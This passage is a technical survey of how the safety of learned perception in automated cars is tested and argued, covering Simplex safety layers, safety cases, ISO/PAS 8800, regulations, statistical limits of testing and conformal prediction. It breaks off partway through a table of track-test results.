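The safety layer sends the position of a missed obstacle to the learned planner, which proposes a new path. The safety layer checks this path and brakes only if it is unsafe. The learned system also sends lane positions to the safety layer. The car then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores anything beyond the next lane.

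Letting a verified component rely on a neural network's output normally defeats the component's purpose. Bansal and colleagues allow it only for outputs that neither feed into the learned obstacle detector nor depend on it. They argue that lane detection qualifies, and that the car must detect lanes correctly to drive safely anyway. The safety layer must not use a processing step that also feeds the obstacle detector, because a fault in that step could disable both.

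The researchers tested the exchange of lane information in the CARLA driving simulator, with ten runs for each design and situation. The learned system was TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving model. In every run, they made it drive as if the obstacle were not there.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle near the lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
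|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 seconds |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 seconds |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 seconds |

Both safety layers prevented every collision. When the obstacle was only near the lane, Perception Simplex stopped the car in nine runs out of ten, and adding lane information reduced this to three. Each run ended once the car had stopped, so the test does not show how soon it could have driven on. Ten runs are too few for a precise rate, but stopping unnecessarily for even three in ten parked vehicles would be unacceptable in traffic, where a car behind might not stop in time.

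The researchers had to test the other direction in a different simulator because TransFuser++ cannot accept constraints on its path. With a planner that accepts them, the car got past the missed obstacle in 29 of 39 runs instead of stopping in front of it.

The guarantee assumes stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lanes. The last assumption carries some risk, because TransFuser++ computes lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. Neither output depends on the other, but heavy rain could make both wrong. Suppose this happens, and an uncorrected obstacle error always makes the car drive unsafely. If the lane error has a 50% chance of making the car drive unsafely and a 50% chance of misleading the safety layer, Bansal and colleagues' formulas give a probability of unsafe driving of 50% under Perception Simplex, 75% under Synergistic Simplex and 100% with no safety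 layer. Bansal and colleagues accept the extra risk of Synergistic Simplex in return for fewer stops, and point out that neither design guarantees safety when the lanes are wrong.

### Judging only the whole vehicle

Developers usually train an end-to-end driving model such as TransFuser++ on recorded driving, with a loss that grows as the model's path departs from the recorded one. They don't have to decide what information a detector should pass to a planner, so the model can learn to use details that a list of bounding boxes would leave out, such as which way a pedestrian is looking.

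Salay and colleagues objected to end-to-end models in 2017. Under ISO 26262, engineers should divide software into components that people can understand and check one at a time. An end-to-end model has no such components. Engineers may find a part of the network that seems to detect pedestrians, but retraining on slightly different data can change it arbitrarily. Salay and colleagues added that an end-to-end model may in some cases need exponentially more training data than a system with a programmed structure. They recommended that the standard not encourage end-to-end models.

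Supporters can reply that the whole vehicle is easier to specify than its detector, because "do not hit anyone" can be stated without defining a pedestrian in pixels, and it is usually clear whether a test ended in a collision. Testing the whole vehicle can also reveal problems that component tests miss, such as SMIRK's collision with the running pedestrian.

Developers have also made end-to-end models less opaque by training them to return detections along with the path. TransFuser++ returns objects and lanes, which is why Bansal and colleagues could attach a safety layer to it. Testers can score these detections against labels, as with any other detector. But a model may detect a pedestrian without using that information to choose its path, or return no box for a pedestrian and still avoid them. SparseDrive's paths became safer after a change to its detection training, which suggests that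 detection can influence the path, but developers have to show this link for each model.

Closed-loop simulation tests the vehicle's path directly. Developers can run every new version of an end-to-end model through the same thousands of scenarios before releasing it, which is the best available way to compare two versions quickly. Simulation can reveal a failure only if a person or a search program has put the relevant object into a scenario and the model responds to the simulated object as it would to a real one.

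Crash statistics avoid the second problem because they come from real roads. Operators of driverless cars compare their crashes per kilometre with those of human drivers, and a large, well-matched difference is strong evidence that the fleet has been safer overall. Matching matters because risk varies with factors such as the type of road. According to figures that Gottschalk and colleagues cite, German roads overall had 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres in 2019, while motorways had 1.1. A fleet that drove only on motorways, exactly as well as people do there, would appear almost four times as safe as the average driver.

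Even a fair comparison with human drivers shows little about how an automated fleet handles a rare object. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million kilometres, and the fleet has 40 in 100 million kilometres, which is 60% fewer. Suppose also that a car meets an overturned lorry once in 10 million kilometres, so the fleet has met ten. The fleet could have crashed into all ten because its model never recognises an overturned lorry, and its total would still be 40. The lower crash rate is a sound reason to let the fleet drive, but it does not show that the cars stop for overturned lorries.

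New software makes this harder. If the operator drives those 100 million kilometres in a year and releases a new version every month, each version covers about 8 million kilometres and has a 43% chance of not meeting an overturned lorry before it is replaced. Kilometres driven by earlier versions count as evidence only to the extent that developers can show the new version drives like the old ones, and in an end-to-end model any part of the behaviour may have changed. With a separate safety layer like Depth Clustering, developers can retrain the rest of the system without repeating the proof about stationary obstacles, but they must retest how the new version responds to moving people.

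## Replacing the pass-or-fail check with an assurance argument

Many safety engineers want developers to combine their evidence in an assurance argument, a structured case that the remaining risk is acceptable, because no single test can show whether a pedestrian detector is safe enough. A proof that the detector tolerates faint noise does not cover fog, a dataset that covers many conditions does not show what the network has learned from it, and a safety layer for stationary obstacles does not protect a child who steps off the kerb.

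An assurance argument starts with a main claim and its context, the conditions under which the claim has to hold. Developers break the claim into smaller ones until they can support each with a test result, a calculation or a review. Engineers usually call the argument and its evidence a safety case. Individual tests still pass or fail, but somebody has to judge whether the results together justify the main claim.

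### A small argument about a pedestrian crossing

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, start with one requirement for the whole car: it must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. They consider a car driving on UK roads in daylight and varying weather, at up to 60 km/h, with pedestrians who cross only at the crossing.

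They derive three requirements for the detector. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must find everyone on it or within a metre of it. It must not miss anyone in more than one frame in five, and it must place each person to within 50 centimetres. A simplified argument built on these requirements could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Finding pedestrians at 50 metres leaves enough room to stop | Braking calculation for a damp road | The road may be icy |
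| The car can tolerate one missed frame in five | The next component ignores changes that last a single frame | Misses may come in longer runs |
| The detector misses nobody in more than one frame in five | Tests on labelled video | People on the road may be harder to see than those in the video |
| The test images represent UK crossings | Review of the images against the ODD | The reviewers may have overlooked a condition |
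| The labels are correct | Second check of a random sample | Errors may remain outside the sample |

For each doubt, developers can collect more evidence, narrow the ODD or explain why they accept the risk.

Writing down the steps also lets a reviewer find errors that they could not find from the finished requirement alone. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking on a damp road slows a car by about 20 km/h per second, and conclude that a car travelling at 60 km/h needs around 50 metres to stop. At that rate, the car would stop in three seconds and cover only 25 metres. The error is on the safe side, because the extra 25 metres allow 1.5 seconds to react before braking.

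The researchers then trained a detector on JAAD, a public set of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe, and compared the evidence with the claims. The videos contained no British "pelican" crossings, no fog, nobody running and nobody with an umbrella. In most images, the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres.

The test results were also weakest for small, distant pedestrians, the cases most important to the assurance argument. The log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over a range of false-detection rates, was 8% for fully visible people 100 to 200 pixels high and 47% for those 50 to 75 pixels high. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult 50 metres away would be about 35 pixels high, smaller than anyone counted in the test. Gauerhof and colleagues could not check the limit of one missed frame in five because they lacked the software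 to produce that evidence.

The argument for this detector therefore fails, but the developers now know which images to collect and which test to build next. They could not have learned this from a single poor score.

### Connecting crashes to missed frames

The small argument does not show how many crashes a limit of one missed frame in five would allow. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, found the same gap in published work on safety cases. One template contained a sample limit on crashes per million miles and a sample claim that a detector finds traffic lights in 87% of images, but no steps connecting the two.

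They fill this gap with probabilities. For each situation in which wrong detections could cause a crash, they multiply three numbers:

crash rate in one situation = *E* × *M* × *C*

*E* is how often the car meets the situation, *M* is the chance that the detector then makes a dangerous sequence of errors, and *C* is the chance that such a sequence ends in a crash. Adding up the figures for all the situations, plus an allowance for any the engineers overlooked, gives an upper limit on how often the detector causes crashes.

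As an invented example, take a developer who accepts one crash per 10 million miles from pedestrians missed at crossings. If the car meets a pedestrian at a crossing every 10 miles, it has a million encounters in that distance. With the cautious assumption that every dangerous miss causes a crash (*C* = 1), the detector may make one dangerous miss per million encounters. Salay and colleagues divide *M* further by conditions that affect perception, such as light:

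| Light | Share of encounters | Dangerous misses per million encounters in this light | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary daylight | 90% | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Low sun | 10% | 8 | 0.80 |
| Both | 100% | | 0.98 |

The detector only just meets the target, and low sun accounts for about four-fifths of the risk. The developer can now decide whether to improve detection in low sun or keep the car off the road at those times.

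Going from encounters to single frames is harder because a miss in one frame often repeats in the next, as with stop signs. Salay and colleagues treat errors caused by rain as independent from frame to frame but expect errors caused by a reflective car to persist, so they allow a different formula for each condition.

Every step above the test results is a mathematical deduction, so a reviewer who accepts the numbers at the bottom must also accept the total, but those numbers can be disputed. To estimate the share of situations that were overlooked, Salay and colleagues suggest using a US list of crash types that covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles, and treating the other 0.6% as overlooked. They acknowledge that this assumes data about human drivers apply to automated cars, which may crash in ways that people rarely do.

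The margin for sampling error also needs correcting. It is proportional to √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*N*), where *m* is the measured error rate and *N* the number of test images, so it falls to zero when *m* is zero. A detector that made no errors on 100 images would get an error limit of zero, even though a detector that misses one person in 50 has a 13% chance of passing the same test. An exact binomial limit avoids this problem.

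### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, makes the assurance argument central to the safety of AI in production vehicles. ISO published it in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", which is not yet a full international standard. It adapts ISO 26262's approach to malfunctions and extends ISO 21448's approach to functional insufficiencies, such as failing to detect a person in a pale coat in glare. It also applies to AI that ISO 21448 does not cover, such as AI in an engine controller.

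The document sets out principles from which each project builds its own argument. ISO explains that AI applications are too varied, and the technology is changing too quickly, for it to set detailed requirements that would make every system safe enough. For instance, a minimum recall suitable for emergency braking would be of no use for an engine controller.

Hawkins describes how developers begin with a rough definition of the inputs and refine it, along with the safety requirements, as they learn from design, testing and safety analysis. Each refined requirement must trace back to a safety requirement from outside the AI system, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of failure. If the AI system meets its requirements for only some inputs, the developers must report this to the team responsible for the larger system. In the stop-sign example, they would report how strong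 the haze can get before the detector no longer meets its requirements.

A team could abuse this freedom by weakening a requirement until its detector passes. ISO/PAS 8800 makes that harder by requiring the team to justify why the refined requirements are still sufficient. To lower a recall target from 95% to 90%, the team would have to explain why the car stays safe when the detector misses twice as many objects.

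ISO/PAS 8800 also keeps much of ordinary verification. Every test case for an AI component must have pass/fail criteria. Developers must choose the cases by established methods, such as boundary value analysis, and test both the separate components and the integrated system. They need evidence that the system meets its requirements, and validation must then confirm that it meets its safety requirements within the larger system.

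Verification must also provide "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". This is much harder to show than conformity. A detector might respond to people on posters, or detect pedestrians only when they are on a pavement. Developers can test for either behaviour once they suspect it, but they cannot list every unintended behaviour. ISO's requirement for confidence is realistic, but it leaves an assessor to decide how much is enough.

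### AMLAS, UL 4600 and the SMIRK safety case

Developers can choose between several guides to writing the argument. One is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which the University of York published in 2021 for the learned component. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with its own argument, for which AMLAS supplies a pattern, and the whole process produces 34 documents, datasets and other items.

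UL 4600, which the US standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers the whole autonomous vehicle, including its maintenance and the company's safety culture. It lists topics that a safety case must address, requires independent assessment, and calls for measurements that show when a claim is no longer true. Neither guide sets a minimum recall. A carmaker could use AMLAS to write the detector's part of a UL 4600 safety case.

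The SMIRK braking system has an unusually complete public safety case for a learned component. Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS and published the code, the images and the argument. Reviewers inspected the requirements in formal meetings, and a table links each data requirement to the detector requirements it supports. The safety case is large even though SMIRK's ODD is very small.

Some of its evidence is narrow. To show that the car does not brake for objects other than pedestrians, the team used five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, so the detector never had to tell a pedestrian from a dog or a signpost. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator limits this kind of evidence, because its scenes contain only what somebody has added.

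### What authorities accept

Regulators have also begun to build their rules for driverless vehicles around safety cases. In June 2026 the UN Economic Commission for Europe, whose vehicle rules apply well beyond Europe, adopted two parallel texts. The first is UN Regulation No. 185, described by the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs (2026) as provisions for approving vehicles with automated driving systems. The second is a Global Technical Regulation for countries to write into their own law. Countries can apply it through self-certification, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide by the company AUTOCRYPT.

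The Global Technical Regulation requires a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after launch, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* says the January draft required the system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. According to minutes from March that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, both drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

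These rules, and the national ones that follow, concern the vehicle or its whole driving system. An outside assessor may still reach the detector through the safety case:

| Rules | Outside check before normal use | Outside examination of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | An approval authority assesses the driving system | Possible through the safety case, but the published summaries mention no separate test |
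| EU regulation of 2022 on automated driving systems | An authority reviews the safety concept, audits safety management and tests the vehicle | Possible through the safety documents |
| US federal law | None, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles | None before sale |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government authorises vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally | Possible, but the Act sets no separate test |
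| China's pilot programme | Ministries approve models after vehicle tests and a safety assessment | Possible as part of the assessment |

Several of these systems are still changing. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the UN rules take effect in January 2027. The UK government planned to have its full scheme in place in the second half of 2027. In December 2025, China approved its first two car models for conditional automation, in which a driver must be ready to take over.

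The United States endorsed the new UN regulation, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), but manufacturers would not have to follow it until the country adopted the text through its own rule-making. In January 2025, the federal road safety agency had proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would review parts of a company's safety case and safety management.

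There are good reasons not to write a detector test into law. A minimum mAP would not make sense for an end-to-end model without a separate detector, and would be a poor guide to safety even for a conventional system. Siddartha Khastgir, quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), describes the UN rules as technology-neutral. But this neutrality gives assessors a lot of discretion, so one might ask for the detector's misses broken down by distance, clothing and weather, while another might accept a single average. Draft UN guidance covers safety cases and assessment procedures, but GlobalAutoRegs notes that it introduces no new obligations.

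Authorities still use pass-or-fail tests for automatic emergency braking. Under UN Regulation No. 152, for example, a car must brake for a pedestrian dummy on a test track. This test checks the detector indirectly, and only with a few dummies in known conditions.

### Arguments written to suit their conclusion

Critics of safety cases object that the people who write them usually want to sell the product. A developer can pick favourable evidence, leave out an awkward hazard and still produce a document in which every claim has support.

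In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe. The company acting as independent adviser had not corrected them.

Even an honest and open safety case can contain such errors. One of SMIRK's requirements is that in 99% of sequences of five images, the system must not miss a pedestrian in more than one image. That allows 1% of sequences to break the limit, but the criterion in the test results allows 3%. With the check for unfamiliar images switched on, 2.3% of sequences broke the limit, so SMIRK met the 3% criterion but failed the original requirement. Borg and colleagues report that it met the requirement. The change from 1% to 3% may be a clerical slip.

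Supporters of safety cases recommend recording counter-arguments next to the claims. They call a specific reason to doubt a claim a "defeater", and developers must either answer it or weaken the claim. SMIRK has to identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance. A possible defeater is that its check for unfamiliar images might reject people whose clothes were missing from the training set. That set contained no road workers, but the final test images did, and the published counts show what happened:

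| Person in the final test images | Misses without the check | Misses with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Road worker | 54 | 2,600 |
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |

All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres. About 29,000 of the images show the road worker at that range, so the complete system missed him in roughly 9% of them, above the limit of 7%. The average miss rate for all three people was only 3.2%, which is why SMIRK passed. Borg and colleagues gave children special attention as the most difficult group, but at this range the system missed only 0.8% of them. If somebody had written down the defeater about clothing, the team would have had a reason to check the road worker as well.

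Independent assessment is another safeguard, but it depends on what the assessors look for. Engineers who had not trained SMIRK's detector ran the final tests and also concluded that it met every requirement. Outsiders can find the problems with the road worker and the 3% criterion because the team published its counts. Carmakers have strong reasons not to publish theirs. SMIRK's industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team largely removed the records of who had contributed what. If the counts are unpublished, an assessor needs access to the detailed results and permission to run new tests.

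Field data can refute a claim even if the developer wants it to be true. The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service and report on their performance, and ISO/PAS 8800 includes periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument. In the earlier example, the developer claimed no more than one dangerous miss per million encounters. If the cars recorded five in their first 100,000 encounters, the claim would almost certainly be false. If they recorded none, that would only weakly support the claim, because even at ten times the claimed rate they would have a 37% chance of recording none.

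Experience on the road can test an assurance argument only if somebody notices the detector's misses. A car does not log a pedestrian its detector missed unless another sensor, a passenger or a collision reveals the error. Developers also need to state beforehand how many misses would refute the argument's claim. Otherwise, they can revise the argument after each incident and keep its conclusion.

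## Can tests show how often a detector will fail on the road?

A safety case, a backup channel and a target derived from driving all depend on an estimate of how often the detector fails. The obvious way to get one is to show the detector many pedestrians and count the misses. If it misses each pedestrian independently with probability *p*, the chance that it finds all of *n* pedestrians is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on *p*:

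*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a detector finds all of 3,000 pedestrians, testers can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below one in 1,000. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. To show a rate below one in a million, testers need about three million pedestrians and no misses. A single miss raises the number to 4.7 million, and five misses raise it to 10.5 million.

### Why frames do not count as trials

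Camera frames can't each be counted as an independent trial. At 30 frames a second, a pedestrian who stays in view for six seconds appears in 180 frames, and, as with stop signs, a miss in one frame often repeats in the next. A camera records three million frames in about 28 hours, but they amount to fewer than three million independent trials.

A formula from survey statistics shows how little the extra frames add. If each encounter provides *m* frames, and the detector's errors in any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, the frames are worth this many independent ones:

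*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With *m* = 180 and *ρ* = 0.5, the result is about two.

Testers therefore have to count encounters. If a car meets a pedestrian at a crossing every 10 miles, as in the earlier example, three million encounters take 30 million miles, or a million hours at 30 mph. Someone also has to label who was at each crossing, and labeling errors must be much rarer than the misses the labels are meant to reveal. Even encounters are not fully independent if many of them happen on the same foggy morning.

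Proposed targets for perception are often stricter still. Hoss and colleagues describe one proposal that allows one safety-critical failure per billion hours, and infer that a car would have to drive about a billion hours without one. That test is too short for 95% confidence, because a car at the limit would pass it 37% of the time. By the rule of three, the car would need three billion hours without a failure. Another proposal, for perception alone, allows one failure per 10 million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a failure, or 900 million miles at 30 mph.

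### The 2016 mileage estimate

The best-known calculation of this kind, for whole cars, is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND. It found that clear statistical evidence of safety would take hundreds of millions of miles of test driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Americans then had roughly one road death per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. Showing that it was slightly better would take far more miles, because testers would have to tell two similar rates apart. Paddock said in Automotive Fleet's *New Testing Methods Urged for Self-Driving Cars* that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions.

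Crash rates are easier to measure than death rates because crashes are much more common. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bishop read from RAND's graph that a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates, for example 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that this would work only if the cars met the same range of conditions as human drivers, and equally often. Robotaxi fleets have since driven much farther than 10 million miles, but their crash rates reflect the performance of the whole car and can hide a detector's failure on a rare object.

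Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers needed new ways to test. Several of these work better for a detector than for a whole car.

### Shortening the drive

A detector does not change what the camera sees, so developers can run every new version on old recordings. Once they have recorded and labelled three million encounters, testing the next version takes only computing time. But a new camera makes the recordings less relevant. The test also stops being independent if developers study the misses, retrain the network to fix them and run it on the same encounters again.

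Developers can also seek out difficult conditions. Suppose 1% of encounters take place in low sun. To show that misses in low sun add less than one per million encounters overall, developers need to show a miss rate below one in 10,000 in low sun, which takes 30,000 low-sun encounters. They would have to collect three million encounters in ordinary driving to get that many. By recording only at sunrise and sunset, they might finish a hundred times sooner.

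The saving applies only to low sun. Showing that the detector misses at most one in a million of the remaining 99% of encounters still takes about three million of them. Testers also need to know whether low sun accounts for 1% of encounters or 5%, and they cannot choose to record a condition nobody has thought of. Hoss and colleagues note that a draft predecessor of ISO 21448 mentions both expert-designed scenarios and large-scale random recording.

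Engineers can easily test rare conditions in simulation, and a search program can steer the simulation towards failures. If such a program tries 1,000 scenarios and the detector fails in 300, the 30% is not a failure rate for the road, because the program was looking for failures. To estimate that rate, engineers would have to weight each scenario by how often drivers meet it. They would still need road tests, which Hoss and colleagues consider pivotal because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to simulate.

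### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction uses a detector's past errors to put a margin around its new predictions. Suppose engineers have 99 detections whose true boxes they know. They sort the errors in the position of the left edge from smallest to largest and take the 90th, say 6 pixels. On the next detection, the true left edge has at least a 90% chance of being within 6 pixels of the predicted one.

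If 99 known errors and one new error are equally likely to occur in any order, the new one has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. For *n* known errors and a permitted failure rate of *α*, engineers take the error at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, counting from the smallest. This works for any network, but only if the old and new data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their probabilities.

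A box has four edges, and each can fall outside its margin. If each edge has a 10% chance of doing so, all four are within their margins at least 60% of the time. To guarantee that all four are within their margins at least 90% of the time, each edge's chance of falling outside must be no more than 2.5%.

Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, tested this on three sets of driving images, with an allowed failure rate of 10% per edge. The enlarged boxes contained the whole true box in 75% of cases on KITTI, 74% on BDD and 72% on CODA, all above the guaranteed 60%. However, the boxes were large. On BDD, their IoU with the true boxes averaged only 0.43. At that IoU, an enlarged box that fully contains the true one has 2.3 times its area. Making the margins wider for uncertain detections and narrower for the rest raised the average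 IoU to 0.46 but lowered the coverage to 72%.

These guarantees apply only to objects that the detector found. A missed pedestrian has no box and therefore no margin. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* addresses this by first choosing the confidence threshold from labelled images. With an average loss of *R* on *n* images, for instance the share of objects missed, the threshold must satisfy

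*nR* / (*n* + 1) + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

The expected loss on a new exchangeable image is then at most *α*. In the 2025 paper, a loss based on the number of boxes kept measured 1.9% on COCO, against a limit of 2%.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, repeated the experiment and largely confirmed its results, but their enlarged boxes were much smaller than the published ones. They suspect that the original software misplaced boxes when it processed several images at once. In their check, processing images in batches cut the detector's average precision from 45.1 to 10.7. The published results still stayed within their overall limit because larger errors produce larger margins. A conformal guarantee can therefore hold even when the detector is very poor and the enlarged boxes are too large to be of much use.

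The method still needs at least 999,999 labelled images to guarantee a limit of one miss in a million, even if the detector misses nobody in them, because the term 1 / (*n* + 1) must not exceed *α*. A guarantee with 95% confidence for the particular set of images that engineers collected would take about three million. The method needs fewer only because its guarantee is an average over all the sets they might have collected.

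### When the weather breaks the assumption

Images drawn at random from one set of drives are exchangeable, but a morning of fog over a city breaks that assumption. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) cautions that the guarantee may fail when the data change, and that average coverage does not imply coverage for each subgroup. For example, if 90% of objects appear in daylight, margins that hold for 95% of daytime objects and 45% of night-time ones still hold for 90% overall.

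Taylor and colleagues measured how much this matters for YOLOv8x, a camera detector trained on everyday photographs. They allowed it to miss 20% of objects, a very lenient limit. With a single threshold for all bad weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. With a threshold chosen on clear days, it missed between 28% and 36% at night.

Choosing a separate threshold for each condition brought the misses back within the limit. In fog, rain, snow and sand, this resulted in between 1.6 and 6.2 false detections per image. At night there were between 43 and 117, too many for any planner to use. The car must also identify which condition it is in, and the researchers' attempts to recognise fog from the camera image failed. Between 11% and 18% of objects received no matching box at any usable confidence, so no threshold could have kept misses within a 10% limit.

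Ries and colleagues present their CODA result as a test under changed conditions, since their detector was trained on BDD. But they calculated the margins from 80% of the CODA detections and tested them on the other 20%, so only the detector was tested under new conditions. The result shows that engineers can recalculate margins after a change if they have labelled data from the new setting. It does not show that the old margins would still have held.

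### Testing whether a target still holds

ISO 21448 gives an example of a statistical argument that assumes a single environment. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) examines what happens in a second environment. The study used lidar to detect cars, but the same question applies to camera detectors.

One detector combines four networks, at least three of which must find an object for it to count as a detection. The software calculates an uncertainty for each detection, either from the disagreement between the networks' boxes or from the networks' average confidence, and rejects the detection if the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Its performance target limits the average share of wrong detections among those left in a frame, for example to 1%.

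Patel and Jung chose thresholds on nearby cars and applied them unchanged to distant ones. They did the same from clear weather to rain and from KITTI to nuScenes, then repeated all three transfers in reverse. For each transfer, they calculated a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections. A transfer met the target if the whole interval was within the limit and missed it if the whole interval was above the limit. Otherwise, the result was inconclusive.

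Counting every frame as independent gave a decision in 168 of 240 tests. At the 1% limit, one type of threshold clearly failed when moved from nuScenes to KITTI. At a looser limit of 10%, thresholds also failed on distant cars and in rain. Counting whole recorded sequences instead gave a decision in only five tests, all of them passes at the 10% limit.

Patel and Jung had too few recordings to choose and test a threshold for the 1% limit. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, choosing the threshold requires at least 299 independent sequences without a wrong detection, and testing it requires another 368. For a 0.1% limit, choosing the threshold alone requires 2,995 sequences. Patel and Jung had 150 scenes from nuScenes, including 24 in daytime rain, and 45 drives from KITTI. Some of the nuScenes scenes come from the same continuous drive, so there may be fewer than 150 independent sequences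 among them.

In the frame-level results, transferred thresholds that met the 1% limit kept at most 29% of the correct detections, so the planner would not have received the other detected cars. Patel and Jung therefore recommend a separate target for missed objects.

In rain, the average share of wrong detections among those accepted rose from 9% to 17%, partly because wrong detections had become more common. Yet AUROC, a widely used score that measures the chance that a wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a correct one, improved slightly from 0.844 to 0.856. The rainy scenes also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not be the only cause of these changes.

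These error rates are a poor guide to production cars, because the detector had about half the usual training and found only 40% of the labelled cars in nuScenes. The minimum number of sequences is more widely useful because it does not depend on the detector or the sensor.

### New places, cameras and artificial fog

Detectors also lose accuracy when they are used in another country, as earlier lidar studies cited by Patel and Jung have shown. For cameras, Taylor and colleagues report a test of a detector trained on nuImages, which was recorded in Boston and Singapore, and tested on BDD, which was recorded elsewhere in the United States. The detector missed 58.1% of the objects, while only 13.2% of its detections were false. The test required an IoU of just 0.1, so badly drawn boxes can't explain many of the misses. Some of the objects would have been hard to find in any city, but the detector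 also used a confidence threshold set on nuImages, and a car in a new city would likewise use a threshold set on data from elsewhere.

A gain on artificial fog is weak evidence of a gain on a foggy road. One method for adapting detectors to fog raised the mAP on street scenes with computer-generated fog from 23.41 to 42.34. But on real fog photographs, Taylor and colleagues measured 20.41 for this method and 21.44 for the detector they compared it with. In an older study, training with artificial fog raised the average precision for cars on real images from 30.5 to 35.3, but the test used only 33 images.

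Vassilev and colleagues compared simulation with real driving in their 2026 stop-sign study. They simulated a car approaching a sign at 30 mph and combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four levels of occlusion. This made 972 scenarios, and another 1,056 added harsher weather and altered signs. Five detectors processed each approach. The detectors passed if their average confidence reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road.

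Of the weather settings, fog and a low sun impaired detection most. Occlusion alone could also impair it severely. In clear weather, with an ambulance hiding part of the sign, the average confidence was almost zero at the stopping distance and reached 0.75 only about 13.5 metres from the sign. In a rainy night scene, the average confidence rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 as the car got closer, and then rose again.

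The researchers also made two real drives with a person standing in front of a stop sign. At 10 mph, the average confidence passed 0.75 at about 28 metres, dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres and recovered just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. At 25 mph, the average confidence was still zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres, where all five detectors missed the sign.

Both drives showed the late and unstable detection that had appeared in simulation. But two drives cannot show whether such failures happen as often on the road as in the simulator, or which real fog corresponds to its 33% setting. Vassilev and colleagues describe the agreement as qualitative and acknowledge that their simulator, CARLA, simplifies weather and leaves out motion blur.

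The pass mark is also oddly strict. If four detectors have a confidence of 0.9 and the fifth finds nothing, the average is 0.72 and the approach fails. All five were trained on everyday photographs instead of driving images, so a carmaker's own detector might do much better.

### Eleven cars on a test track

Track tests use real cameras and production software. Hsu reports tests, supervised by the US road safety agency, of 11 vehicles from model year 2020 made by 10 manufacturers. Each vehicle drove at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy with moving arms. The dummy crossed from the near side of the road at 5 km/h, ran across from the far side at 8 km/h, stood facing away from the car, or walked away from it at 5 km/h. The tests took place in daylight and on an unlit track at night, with headlights on low or high beam. There was no bad weather, glare or other traffic.

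The testers recorded whether the car gave a forward collision warning. These are the runs with a warning, out of all runs:

| Vehicle | Day: crossing | Day: not crossing | Low beam: crossing | Low beam: not crossing | High beam: crossing | High beam: not crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11/11 | 10/10 | 8/8 | 10/10 | 7/7 | 8/8 |
| 2 | 7/8 | 8/8 | 3/6 | 5/6 | 9/9 | 6/6 |
| 3 | 8/8 | 5/5 | 3/6 | 6/6 | 11/11 | 10/10 |
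| 4 | 0/6 | 6/6 | 0/7 | 4/7 | 0/6 | 5/6 |
| 5 | 10/10 | 4/8 | 8/8 | 0/4 | 10/10 | 3/7 |
| 6 | 8/9 | 10/10 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/8 |
| 7 | 11/11 | 1/5 | 11/11 | 3/4 | 10/10 | 11/11 |
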